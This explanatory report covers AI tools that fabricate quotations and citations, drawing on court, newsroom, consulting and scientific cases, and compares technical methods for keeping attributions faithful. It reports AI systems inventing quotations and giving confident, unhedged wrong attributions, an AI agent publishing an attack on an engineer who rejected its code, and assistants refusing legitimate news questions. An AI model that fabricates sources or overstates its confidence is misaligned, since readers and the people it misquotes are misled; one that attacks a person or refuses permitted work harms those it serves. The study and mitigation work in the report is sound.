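Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder suit against the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers found that his opinion misstated the outcomes of several cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. Lawyers in another shareholder suit had already submitted the opinion to a different judge as authority. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools and universities. His order named parties who were not in the case and relied on declarations from people whose testimony was not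 in the record.

Both judges explained the errors in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October 2025. Neals wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order. Both judges said that staff had released the drafts before the citation check their chambers normally performed. The explanation is plausible, but it means that neither judge had compared his ruling with its sources before it took effect.

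### Two newsrooms

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code submitted by an AI agent. The agent had then published an attack on him. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article quoted. Two days later the site retracted the article. In the *Editor’s Note* (2026), the editor, Ken Fisher, attributed the fabricated quotations to an AI tool and apologised for "a serious failure of our standards".

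The reporter, Benj Edwards, said he had been working from bed with a fever and had tried an experimental AI tool to extract verbatim passages from his sources. The tool would not process Shambaugh's blog post, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He then mistook the resulting paraphrases for Shambaugh's words. Ars Technica later dismissed him, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* confirmed.

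Edwards had the original text and wanted exact quotations. Copying them by hand, or searching the post for each one, would have prevented the error. The site had a policy on AI tools, but evidently no editor compared the quotations with the post before publication. Shambaugh was the first person in a position to notice the error, because he knew what he had written.

The *New York Times* made a similar mistake two months later. On 14 April its Canada bureau chief quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's Conservative leader, as calling politicians who switched parties "turncoats". The quotation also ran in print, on page A7, and stayed online until 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. In its correction, reproduced by Willison (2026), the newspaper said the remark was an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views that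 AI had "rendered as a quotation". It replaced the remark with words from an April speech in which he did not use the word "turncoats".

The summary may have captured Poilievre's opinions reasonably well, so an editor who asked only whether he would say such a thing would have let the quotation through. To catch the error, the newspaper had to check the recording or transcript of the speech. Poilievre, a politician with a press office, was also better placed than most people to get a misquotation corrected, yet the correction took 17 days.

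In a third case, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), a European journalist apologized for using AI that fabricated quotations. A Dutch freelance journalist spotted the suspicious quotations. The article's writer, who was one of the people misquoted, objects that blaming a chatbot shows little accountability.

### The Deloitte report

The Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss obligations, and published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a welfare law academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited his colleague, the constitutional lawyer Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book he had never heard of, which turned out not to exist. The report also attributed other invented works to real academics, including one at Lund University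 in Sweden.

The report also attributed an invented quotation to a federal judge in a case about Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that had demanded money from welfare recipients. It misspelled the judge's name as well. The invented quotation was a more serious error than the false references because it gave a government department a false account of what a court had said about the law on welfare debts.

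Deloitte should have opened each source before delivering the report, and the department could have checked the judgment before publishing the report. Both presumably trusted work that looked properly referenced. Rudge recognised the false book because he knew Crawford's field, which few readers of a government report would know.

In October 2025 the department published a revised version that removed the quotation and the invented references. It disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. Rudge was less convinced, because Deloitte had replaced some invented references with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claims had not rested on any particular source. The new references may still support the claims, but if Deloitte found them afterwards,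 the claims were not originally based on them.

Deloitte's embarrassment did not end the problem in consulting. A report on AI by one of its main competitors, KPMG, had similar failures, according to Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...*

### Invented references in scientific papers

The best measurement of how far such errors have spread comes from science, where large databases list most published work. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers against these databases. The papers came from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles, and from three repositories of preprints (papers released before peer review).

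Even before ChatGPT, some references failed to match because their titles were garbled or the databases didn't list them, so the researchers measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its earlier level. In August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a repository used mainly in the social sciences and law. By projecting the trend to the end of the year, they estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025.

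This is an estimate of the total, not a list of proven inventions. The rise could have other causes, but fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more unmatched references. The researchers consider the figure conservative because they checked only whether titles existed, so they would have missed a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't make.

The invented references were spread across many papers, with only a few in each. Authors who cited them tended to have published less than others in their field. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) describes an analysis of 100 invented or corrupted references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. About a third were corrupted but not invented outright.

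Many invented references name people who cannot be matched to any real researcher. Those that name real researchers tend to name prominent ones, who had published 68.8% more papers than researchers named in genuine references from the same month and field. These invented references credit scientists with findings they never reported, and may also take the place of references to less prominent researchers who did the relevant work.

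Existing checks caught few invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions got past its moderators, who are not expected to audit reference lists. The team also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after peer review and editing. Reviewers, who are usually unpaid, judge methods and conclusions, and many probably assume that researchers have read what they cite.

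### Who has the duty to check

The person who adopts a quotation has the clearest duty to check it. A lawyer's signature on a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry, and Will held that lawyers cannot delegate this duty to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. In a 2026 patent case, the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers who had signed filings with fabricated authorities had breached this duty, though it released one from further sanctions. This standard is demanding but fair to professionals, because clients and courts rely on their signatures.

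It is harder to expect the same of someone without a lawyer. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that many such people use AI because they can't get legal help. They must still tell the court and their opponent the truth, but a judge can reasonably treat a first mistake more leniently.

Institutions decide which tools their staff use, how much time they get and who checks their work. The American Bar Association advises that managers at law firms must set clear policies on AI. Policies alone did not prevent the errors at Ars Technica or at Rollo's firm, which had not approved the Perplexity product for general use. The consequences fell mostly on individuals. Ars Technica dismissed Edwards, the *Times* wrote that its reporter should have checked, and the Delaware court fined only Rollo. Individuals partly deserve the blame, but if an institution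 only blames them, the next tired employee may make the same error. The institution also owes a correction to its readers and to the person misquoted, and may face a defamation claim if the invented words harm that person's reputation.

Developers are in the best position to reduce errors for everyone. If Charlotin is right about why cases are falling, developers' work has prevented more false citations than fines have. But a developer usually can't tell whether a quotation will end up in a court filing or a school essay, so it can't do the final check. A developer has a stronger duty when it sells a product for accurate research. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which specialised legal tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those versions are now old, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court still dealt with errors from a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel.

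In June 2026 Willison quoted an argument that organisations should answer for the AI systems they deploy as they would for human employees. Otherwise, the argument went, AI would appeal to employers partly because it excused them from responsibility for mistakes. This reasoning is persuasive for Deloitte and the *Times*, which chose to publish the output under their own names. But it does not excuse a developer that knows its product invents quotations and advertises it as reliable.

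### Is human review enough?

Human review is not enough to catch invented quotations if it only means reading a text to see whether it seems right, because language models are good at producing text that seems right. Professionals and AI companies often answer concerns about these quotations by insisting that a human must review the output, but every case above involved a human who could have done so. LoDuca read the brief, Rollo's firm assigned two people to check citations, and scientific papers went through peer review.

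Comparing a quotation with its source is a much better test. Shambaugh, Rudge and Avianca's lawyers found the errors without special technology, by looking up the case or knowing the original. None of the cases involves a careful person who compared an invented quotation with its supposed source and missed the difference. The method could still fail, and it is less certain for paraphrases, where the checker has to judge meaning.

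These cases may be a biased sample, because they became public after review failed. When an editor deletes an invented quotation before publication, there is no public record of it. Human review may therefore work far more often than the scandals suggest, but nobody has measured its success rate, and the scientific figures show that many errors get past it.

AI saves time in writing but not in checking. A lawyer who can draft a brief in ten minutes may still need a day to read the cases, and will be tempted to skip them or give the job to someone junior. An opponent has a strong reason to check a court filing. Usually no opponent has the same reason to check a newspaper or government report, so its errors may survive until someone like Rudge happens to read it. Software that searches for each quotation can reduce the work, provided a person still reads the passages around the matches.

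### How corrections travel

Castel accidentally helped spread the "Varghese" case by attaching it to his ruling as an example, marked with a warning not to cite it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, imported the text and added links from it to other invented cases. According to UNC Law Library, both removed the text within days and replaced it with an image that researchers could view but not search.

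By June 2026, other courts had cited Castel's ruling 289 times, according to Lexis, while only one had cited the invented case "Varghese", as an example of the danger. Westlaw and Lexis now put warnings on decisions that discuss suspected hallucinations and try not to link the false citations to anything. This works because most American lawyers look up cases through the same few databases, so a warning there reaches almost anyone who might repeat the error.

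News corrections have no such route to the original readers. Ars Technica replaced its article with an editor's note after two days, so anyone who followed the old link would see the retraction. The *Times* could correct its website but not the printed copies. Its correction attracted coverage, and Columbia Journalism Review called it "humiliating", but people who read about the mistake may not have read the false quotation. A reader who saw "turncoats" on page A7 and never returned to the story may still believe that Poilievre said it.

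Correcting a report on the publisher's website does not change the copies that people have already downloaded or quoted. The Deloitte report stood for about three months before it was corrected, long enough for officials to use it. The CorMedix opinion stood for only about three weeks, but lawyers had cited it by then.

Invented references are hardest to remove from the scientific literature because each one can acquire a record of its own. Google Scholar lists works found only in other papers' references, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries there for papers that do not seem to exist. A researcher who searches for the title may find such an entry and conclude that the paper is real, so the only dependable check is to open the paper itself. Correcting the article that first cited the paper does not remove the reference from later papers that copied it. AI developers also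 train models on scientific papers, so a future model may learn the false title from several apparently independent sources.

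## Methods for keeping quotations and citations true to their sources

A short program could have shown that the quotations Ars Technica printed were not in Scott Shambaugh's blog post. Developers can build this check into an assistant, or make it unnecessary by having software copy quotations directly from the source. They can also train models to cite better, or trace a model's output back to its training data.

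A quotation can be accurate word for word and still be misattributed, so it helps to compare these methods on a harder example. Suppose an anonymous local blog reports that a shopkeeper, Tom Dunn, told Councillor Reed that the planned bypass was "a waste of everyone's money", and that Reed replied that it would save lives. A user asks what Reed thinks of the bypass, and the assistant answers that Reed called it "a waste of everyone's money", with a link to the blog. The quoted words appear in the blog, but the blog attributes them to Dunn. The answer also omits Reed's reply, and the blog may not be a reliable record of the conversation.

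### Copying the words instead of generating them

A model that has to write out a quotation can change it even when it has the source text. In an example from *RA-MTR* (2025), a paper on finding quotations to suit a piece of writing, researchers gave Llama 3 a text about a dying rose and a page containing a poem by George Herbert, and asked it to select a line from the page. It instead returned "Sweet dewdrops fall from the sky", from the text about the rose.

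The remedy is to let the model choose the words and have software insert them:

1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages and stores the exact text with its address, publisher and date. For every quotation inside a passage, it also records who spoke the words and who reported them.
2. When a question arrives, a search finds the relevant passages.
3. The model names a passage and returns the words it wants to quote.
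4. Software looks for those words in the stored passage.
5. If it finds them, it copies the stored text into the answer and fills in the speaker, date and link from the record. The model writes the surrounding sentences but cannot edit the quotation.
6. If it finds nothing, the answer contains no quotation.

Models miscount positions and invent passages, according to *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which describes a system for summarising several documents. The system therefore asks the model for the words of a quotation rather than where it starts and ends. Software then looks for an exact match and, if there is none, for the most similar stretch of text.

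In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a search tool for more than 100,000 computational linguistics papers that answers questions only with copied text. They tested how well various models chose the text on 100 query-passage pairs, after marking the relevant words in the passages themselves. Their best model found 45% of the marked words, and 65% of the words it selected were marked. GLM-5, the strongest general language model in the test, found 54% of the marked words, but only 45% of the words it selected were marked. The test used only 20 queries. The scores probably understate how useful the tool is, because people can reasonably disagree about which words answer a query.

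Recski and colleagues call their approach "hallucination-free". The label is accurate for the wording, apart from any errors in converting PDFs to text, but the tool can still copy an irrelevant sentence. It also doesn't need to identify speakers, because most of the words in a research paper are its authors' own. A system for news would have to identify the speaker of each quotation when it stored the article, and one mistake then would put the wrong name on the quotation every time someone retrieved it.

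### Citing sources while writing

Many assistants that search the web use a looser method. Software numbers the retrieved passages, the model adds a number after each claim as it writes, and the software turns the numbers into links. The model still writes the text, including any quotations.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with adding citations to a finished answer, using a small Llama model for nearly all their tests. Retrieval made the biggest difference. On FEVER, a set of claims for fact-checking, it raised the combined precision and recall score for citing while writing from 27% to 77%. The best version reached 94% but covered only 27% of the sources it should have cited. Adding citations afterwards scored 75% and covered 74%.

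The 94% and the 27% are hard to reconcile, because Saxena and colleagues define recall almost exactly as they define coverage. They presumably calculated the two differently, so the general trade-off is more credible than the exact numbers. The trade-off also did not hold on the ALCE questions, where adding citations afterwards did better on both measures.

Developers can also train a model to cite well. The model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. *DR Tulu* (2025), on training a deep research agent, gives a formula for the citation part of the score:

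citation score = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × valid citations

"Valid citations" is the share of cited passage numbers that match a passage the agent retrieved. For "support", another language model judges the recall and precision of each claim's citations, and the program averages the results. An answer whose citations are all valid but support nothing scores 0.4, while one that cites only invented passage numbers scores zero. The formula therefore penalizes irrelevant citations less than invented ones, even though readers find irrelevant ones harder to detect.

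Other researchers reward correction or the ability to find a source:

- *FineRef* (2026) trains a model to write an answer, name the error in each citation and then revise. A revision earns a point if neither the citations nor the answer get worse, so a model can earn it without improving anything.
- *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to search for the paper that a passage cites. The model earns a point only if it picks the same paper as the passage's author.

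The second reward can penalise a good answer. *CiteGuard* (2025), which describes a tool for checking and suggesting citations, includes an example passage on behavioural cloning, a way of training robots by imitation. The passage cited a 1988 paper on a self-driving vehicle, while the tool suggested a 2001 paper on behavioural cloning. Human annotators judged both papers relevant.

Even after training, models can cite the wrong document, and they often cite the right one but can't point to the right words in it. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), one change raised a Qwen model's score for finding the exact evidence from 6 to 24 out of 100, but lowered its score for finding the right document from 58 to 49.

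The other error is the post-rationalised citation. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) come closer than Wallat and colleagues to measuring how common such citations are in ordinary answers. They replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that relies on the passages should repeat the false version, while one that relies on memory will probably keep the true one. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that the passages could have supported came from memory. In one model family, the larger models relied on memory more often.

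When a model answers from memory, it picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so standard support checks did no better than chance at identifying these claims. Abbas and colleagues also compared ten other ways of detecting them. The best compares the model's output with and without the source passages, but it is still too inaccurate to use for corrections. It measures whether the model could make the claim without the passages, and a model that could may still have used them.

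### Checking the finished answer

A program can also check an answer after the model has written it. The program extracts each quotation, its named speaker and its link, then opens the linked page and searches for the quoted words, ignoring differences in punctuation. If it finds them, a model reads the surrounding sentences to identify the speaker. The program then corrects the wording or the name, or deletes the quotation if it found no match. It must repeat the search after any rewriting.

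Checking a quotation's wording against its source is simple and can be very effective. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) describes a project to extract facts from criminal-court opinions in which language models occasionally invented text, especially around special characters and unusual legal terms. Aligning the models' output with the original opinion eliminated the invented text.

Near matches need more care. *Attributable by Construction* uses a common measure of similarity, which counts the characters that must be inserted or deleted to turn one text into the other. By that measure, "We will support the bypass" is 93% similar to "We will not support the bypass", so a program that approved anything above 90% would accept the opposite of what the speaker said. It is safer to use a near match only to locate the passage, and then print the source's own words.

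Most published tests of checking programs concern references, not quotations. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among five AI agents. The first reads the reference from the PDF, and the second looks for it among references the system has already verified. If it isn't there, the third searches the web, and the fourth compares the results with the reference's title, authors and other details. If they don't match, the fifth searches scholarly databases for a final comparison.

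CiteAudit identified 444 of 467 faulty references from real papers (95%) and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 genuine ones (5%), so about three-quarters of its warnings were right. It checked ten references in about 11 seconds. GPT-5.2 working alone wrongly flagged 48% of the genuine references, although it had wrongly flagged none in a separate set containing artificial errors. Results on artificial errors may therefore be a poor guide to how a checker will perform on real papers.

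CiteAudit checks whether a reference exists and has the right details. Despite its paper's subtitle, "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?", it does not check whether the cited paper supports the claim or contains the quoted words.

False alarms would also be a much bigger problem in ordinary use, where faulty references are rarer than in this test (14%). At the rate Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv, 10,000 references would include about 40 invented ones. With the same error rates, CiteAudit would find 38 of them and wrongly flag more than 500 genuine references.

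*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) also identifies false alarms as the main obstacle. The checkers in the study wrongly flagged between 4% and 70% of genuine references. Claude Opus 4.7 found 91% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 15% of the genuine ones. When GPT-5.1 could search scholarly databases, the share of faulty references it found rose from 84% to 97%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing.

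The best results came from a two-stage check in which a rule-based program settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. This found up to 99% of faulty references with about 4% false alarms. But Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat these figures as an upper bound and conclude that a person must still review every flag.

Checking quotations should produce fewer false alarms, because the program searches a specific page rather than a database that may be incomplete. A paywall or a blocked page can still prevent the check. The program should then report that it could not open the source, not that the quotation is false.

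### Training a model to remember its sources

Getting a model to quote from memory and name its source is much harder than having it search, and few researchers have tried it. Of the 134 papers that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed, 25 dealt with attribution from memory, and most of those only evaluated existing models.

Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced Quote-Tuning in *Verifiable by Design*. A model writes several answers to each question, and a program measures how much of each answer appears word for word in Wikipedia. The program then pairs an answer that copies more with one of similar length that copies less, and training teaches the model to prefer the first. With Llama 2, the share of matching text rose from 35% to 55%.

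Quote-Tuning makes text easier for a program to verify, but the program counts any match of 25 characters, which is only about four or five words. A model could join accurate fragments from two articles into a false sentence. The answers also have no quotation marks or links, so readers cannot tell which words come from Wikipedia or from which article.

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, inserted an identifier into each training document, then trained the model to answer questions with the identifier of the right document. The method worked reasonably well on documents made from invented biographies, in which every fact followed a template such as "[name] was born in [city]".

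Real documents were much harder to cite correctly. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model on documents with each title placed at the end of the text. When the model later answered questions about scientific papers, only 2.4% of its citations were right. They then generated questions and answers that taught the link in both directions, from a title to the facts in the document and from a fact to its title. This raised the share of correct citations to 32.6%, while the answers stayed about as accurate as before.

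That is a large improvement, but two-thirds of the citations were still wrong. The software also restricted the model to titles that exist, so every wrong citation named a real document. The scoring was somewhat strict because it accepted only one source per question, even if another also supported the answer.

Citations from memory may be most useful as a backup. Huang and colleagues found that these citations outperformed retrieval when the search results were poor, but retrieval did better when the results were good. Combining the two generally worked best.

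### Tracing an answer to its training text

OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match an answer. It is possible because the institute publishes that data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
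2. Keep the longest and most unusual ones.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by relevance to the question and answer.

The training data of one OLMo model contains 4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tool can search this data quickly because its index is in alphabetical order, like a dictionary. Tracing an answer took 4.5 seconds on average.

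A match shows that the same words exist in the training data, not that the model used that document. Suppose OLMo writes "a waste of everyone's money" and the tool displays ten pages containing the phrase. The model may have learned the phrase from hundreds of other pages, put it together from common words, or learned the underlying claim from a page that worded it differently. To show that one document mattered, researchers would have to retrain the model without it and see whether the answer changed, which is far too expensive. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it.

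The lack of a match does not prove that the model invented the text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name broke the match, and on longer extracts the tool was much worse than a rival method at finding the original. An altered quotation would cause the same problem, because changing one word splits it into shorter phrases that may appear on many unrelated pages.

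### Reed and the shopkeeper

None of the five methods reliably detects all three problems with the quotation attributed to Reed.

| Method | Wrong speaker | Missing reply | Unreliable blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Detected if the record names Dunn | Detected only if the copied text includes the reply | Not detected, unless the store excludes the blog |
| Citing while writing | Sometimes avoided, if training penalised such errors | Rarely avoided | Not detected |
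| Checking afterwards | Detected if the check covers the speaker | Detected only if the check covers the surrounding text | Not detected without a separate check |
| Training to remember | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Tracing | Visible to a reader who opens the document | Visible to a reader who opens the document | The reader has to judge the site |

How well copying and checking prevent misattribution depends on how thoroughly developers build them. A copying system that stores only the page's address would reproduce Dunn's words perfectly but could still credit them to Reed, who reported them. If the system also records the speaker and the reporter in separate fields, it will name Dunn. A checking program that only searches the page for the quoted words would approve an answer that credits Reed, while one that reads the full sentence would probably correct the name.

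Tracing would help only if the blog was in the training data and the tool displayed it. "A waste of everyone's money" is a common phrase, so the tool might filter it out or show unrelated pages.

Correcting the name would still leave a misleading answer. "A shopkeeper told Reed that the bypass was 'a waste of everyone's money'" is accurate, but it does not answer the question about Reed's opinion. A checker would have to notice that the reply matters, which requires understanding what the user wanted to know. Researchers have hardly begun to measure this. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading output and found only three that touched on true statements with misleading framing, and none that focused mainly on them.

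Checking whether the blog is right requires another source, such as a recording or a statement from Reed, because a quotation can match the blog even if the blog is wrong. A developer could limit the assistant to quoting publishers with a record of accuracy, but it would then miss some local news that no established outlet covers.

### Cost, delay and coverage

| Method | Main cost | Added delay | What it covers |
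|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Preparing the stored passages and speaker records | About 0.5 seconds per passage in ACL-Verbatim | Documents in the store |
| Citing while writing | Longer input for the model, and any training | Mostly the time the search takes | Pages the search finds |
| Checking afterwards | Extra searches and model use for every answer | About 11 seconds per ten references in CiteAudit | Sources the program can open |
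| Training to remember | Seven times as much generated text as original text in *Cite Pretrain* | None | Documents used in the training |
| Tracing | A large server with 40 terabytes of fast storage | 4.5 seconds per answer in OLMoTrace | Models with accessible training data |

The delays were measured on different tasks and machines, so they are only roughly comparable. Training's clearest advantage is its lower running costs. According to Huang and colleagues, a retrieval system needs about 130 times as much input for each question. But the model has to be trained on new documents as they appear, which makes training a poor fit for news.

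Checking takes much less computation when a program searches a document instead of giving a model the whole text. In one example from *CiteGuard*, the tool used about 76,000 tokens when it read papers and 19,000 when it searched within them. Looking for an exact quotation takes even less computation, because ordinary software can do it without a language model.

An assistant that quotes the news probably gets the best value by copying the words from the source and then using a model to check the speaker and context. Copying removes most wording errors at little cost per answer, so the more expensive model check can be kept for questions that require judgement. An assistant without its own store of documents can get much of the same benefit by searching the linked page for a quotation before displaying it.

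### Do citations raise trust faster than accuracy?

One objection to this work is that visible citations may make people trust answers more without making the answers more accurate. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested this in March 2024 with 303 people. Participants asked a chatbot any questions and rated their trust in each answer. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw relevant links from a Google search, while others saw links chosen at random from earlier participants' questions.

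People trusted answers more when they included citations, even if the links were random, though they trusted answers with random links less than those with relevant ones. Five links increased trust no more than one did. The researchers added the links after GPT-4 had written the answers, so the citations increased trust without making the answers more accurate.

Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and hovering over a citation number to see the web address was enough to count as a check. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because they were already suspicious or because they saw that the link was irrelevant. The experiment does not establish which.

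The objection is therefore right about citations that nobody has verified. Training a model to produce more of them could leave readers worse off if the links are often wrong. The objection is weaker against copying and checking, which can improve the answer even if the reader never opens a link. A developer could also withhold a citation until a program has confirmed that the page exists and supports the claim, so that readers have more reason to trust the citations they see.

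Showing the quoted passage beside the answer, with its speaker and date, would let readers check the answer at a glance. In the bypass example, they would see Dunn's name and Reed's reply. Ding and colleagues did not test this design. It could also mislead readers, because an exact passage from an unreliable blog may look more convincing than a bare link.

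## How a model should express confidence about where a statement came from

An assistant that cannot open a source has to decide whether to quote it from memory, paraphrase it or admit that it doesn't know what the source said. That decision should depend on provenance confidence, the probability that the named source made the statement. This is separate from the probability that the statement is true.

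In 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies testified to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Television cameras recorded the hearing, so an assistant can be almost certain who made the claim and almost as certain that it is false. By contrast, the remark that "not everything that counts can be counted" is plainly true, but there is no good evidence that Albert Einstein, who usually gets the credit, ever made it. The sociologist William Bruce Cameron published it in 1963.

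If a model reports being "95% sure" of the Einstein quotation, the figure could refer to either probability. Someone who wants to attribute the line to Einstein in a speech needs the probability that he said it, which is low.

### From the document to the exact words

Suppose a user asks, with web search off, what an economist called Marsh thinks of rent control. The model produces a newspaper interview from memory in which she called it "a tax on newcomers". The quotation is right only if the interview exists, Marsh made that point in it, and those were her exact words. For illustration, say the probabilities are:

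- 0.95 that the interview exists
- 0.9 that Marsh made the point, if the interview exists
- 0.6 that the wording is exact, if she made the point

The model then has the gist right with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the wording right with probability 0.855 × 0.6 = 0.513. So even when it is nearly certain of the interview, its chance of quoting it correctly can be only slightly better than even.

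Whether to quote also depends on what an error costs. Let a correct quotation score +1 and a wrong one −9. A correct paraphrase scores +0.6, because it gives the reader less, and a wrong one scores −3. Silence scores 0. If g is the probability that the gist is right and w the probability that the wording is right, then

value of quoting = w − 9(1 − w) = 10w − 9

value of paraphrasing = 0.6g − 3(1 − g) = 3.6g − 3

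For Marsh, quoting is worth −3.87 and paraphrasing 0.078, so the assistant should paraphrase, though this is only slightly better than silence. Setting each formula to zero shows that quoting beats silence when w is above 0.9, and paraphrasing beats silence when g is above 0.833. Quoting also has to beat paraphrasing, which requires w above 0.96 when the model is certain of the gist.

Small errors in the probabilities can change the result. If the chance that the interview exists is 0.92 instead of 0.95, the paraphrase is worth slightly less than silence. Finding the source makes a much bigger difference. If the assistant opens the interview and all three probabilities rise to 0.99, quoting is worth 0.70 and paraphrasing 0.53. An assistant that can search should therefore do so before choosing a hedge.

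### Who should set the penalties

The 0.9 threshold follows entirely from the choice of −9 as the penalty. Quoting is better than staying silent when w exceeds the penalty divided by the sum of the penalty and the reward. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the Marsh quotation just passes. With no penalty, as on most tests that developers use, the model should always quote.

The user gets most of the benefit of a quotation, but a false one does much of its harm to Marsh, who isn't in the conversation and will probably never see the answer. A developer that tunes its model to users' ratings will therefore tend to set the penalty too low, because those ratings don't reflect the harm to her.

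Letting Marsh set the penalty would be no better, because she would benefit if assistants never mentioned remarks she regrets, even genuine ones. A politician could demand a penalty so high that no assistant would ever quote an embarrassing speech. The developer has to set the penalty, but it should publish the thresholds it aims for so that regulators, publishers and the people its assistant quotes can challenge them.

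The penalty should also depend on how much harm a false attribution could do. Wrongly reporting that Marsh dislikes rent control would do her little harm, but wrongly reporting that she admitted falsifying her data could end her career. For that claim, a penalty of 99, which puts the threshold at 0.99, seems more reasonable. Private individuals arguably deserve higher thresholds than ministers, who have press offices to correct the record.

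### Confident answers and disappearing refusals

When ChatGPT's search feature was new, it rarely expressed doubt about where a quotation came from. For *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), the Tow Center gave it 200 quotations, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked it to identify their sources. It got 153 partly or entirely wrong, but used a qualifying word such as "might", or admitted that it could not find the article, only seven times. At least three-quarters of its unhedged answers were therefore at least partly wrong.

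In one answer, ChatGPT attributed a reader's letter in the *Orlando Sentinel* to *Time* magazine. When Tow Center researchers asked twice about the same *Washington Post* article, it credited the *New York Times* the first time and the *Post* the second. OpenAI called the test atypical and objected that the Tow Center had withheld its data. Forty of the quotations came from publishers that blocked ChatGPT's search crawler, which justifies failing to find an article but not naming the wrong one. The product has changed a great deal since the test, so these results describe an earlier version.

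AI assistants refused fewer questions in later tests. In the BBC's test of December 2024, they refused 3% of questions. In the EBU study six months later, they refused 17 of 3,113, or about 0.5%. In NewsGuard's tests, the share of questions that chatbots did not answer fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. NewsGuard linked the change to web search and to a rise in false answers.

Fewer refusals can be an improvement. Twelve of the BBC's original 13 refusals came from Gemini, and they may have reflected caution about political topics more than doubt about the facts. The EBU's Toolkit counts both refusing a legitimate news question and sounding over-confident as failures, and it asks assistants to convey the level of certainty that the evidence warrants. Gemini was over-confident when the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. It denied that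 this had happened and suggested that the user was thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days.

### Whether a model can detect its own guesses

The thresholds are useful only if a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, which is called discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the statements turn out right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) explain in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* why calibration alone is not enough. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

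Researchers often measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues reviewed research in which models answering factual questions from memory mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and scores 0.71. To cut its errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At a score of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and the share fell below 5% only at about 0.95. The simulation used figures from older models, so it is more useful for illustrating the trade-off than for describing current assistants.

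One way to detect a guess is to ask about it repeatedly. In 2023, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues tested this in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* They had each model suggest 1,000 titles on computer science topics, and GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles. They then asked the same model ten times whether each title existed, and three times, in separate sessions, who wrote it. If the three lists of authors disagreed, the title was probably invented. For GPT-4, each approach scored about 0.88 on a measure of how well it separated real titles from invented ones, and combining them did slightly better.

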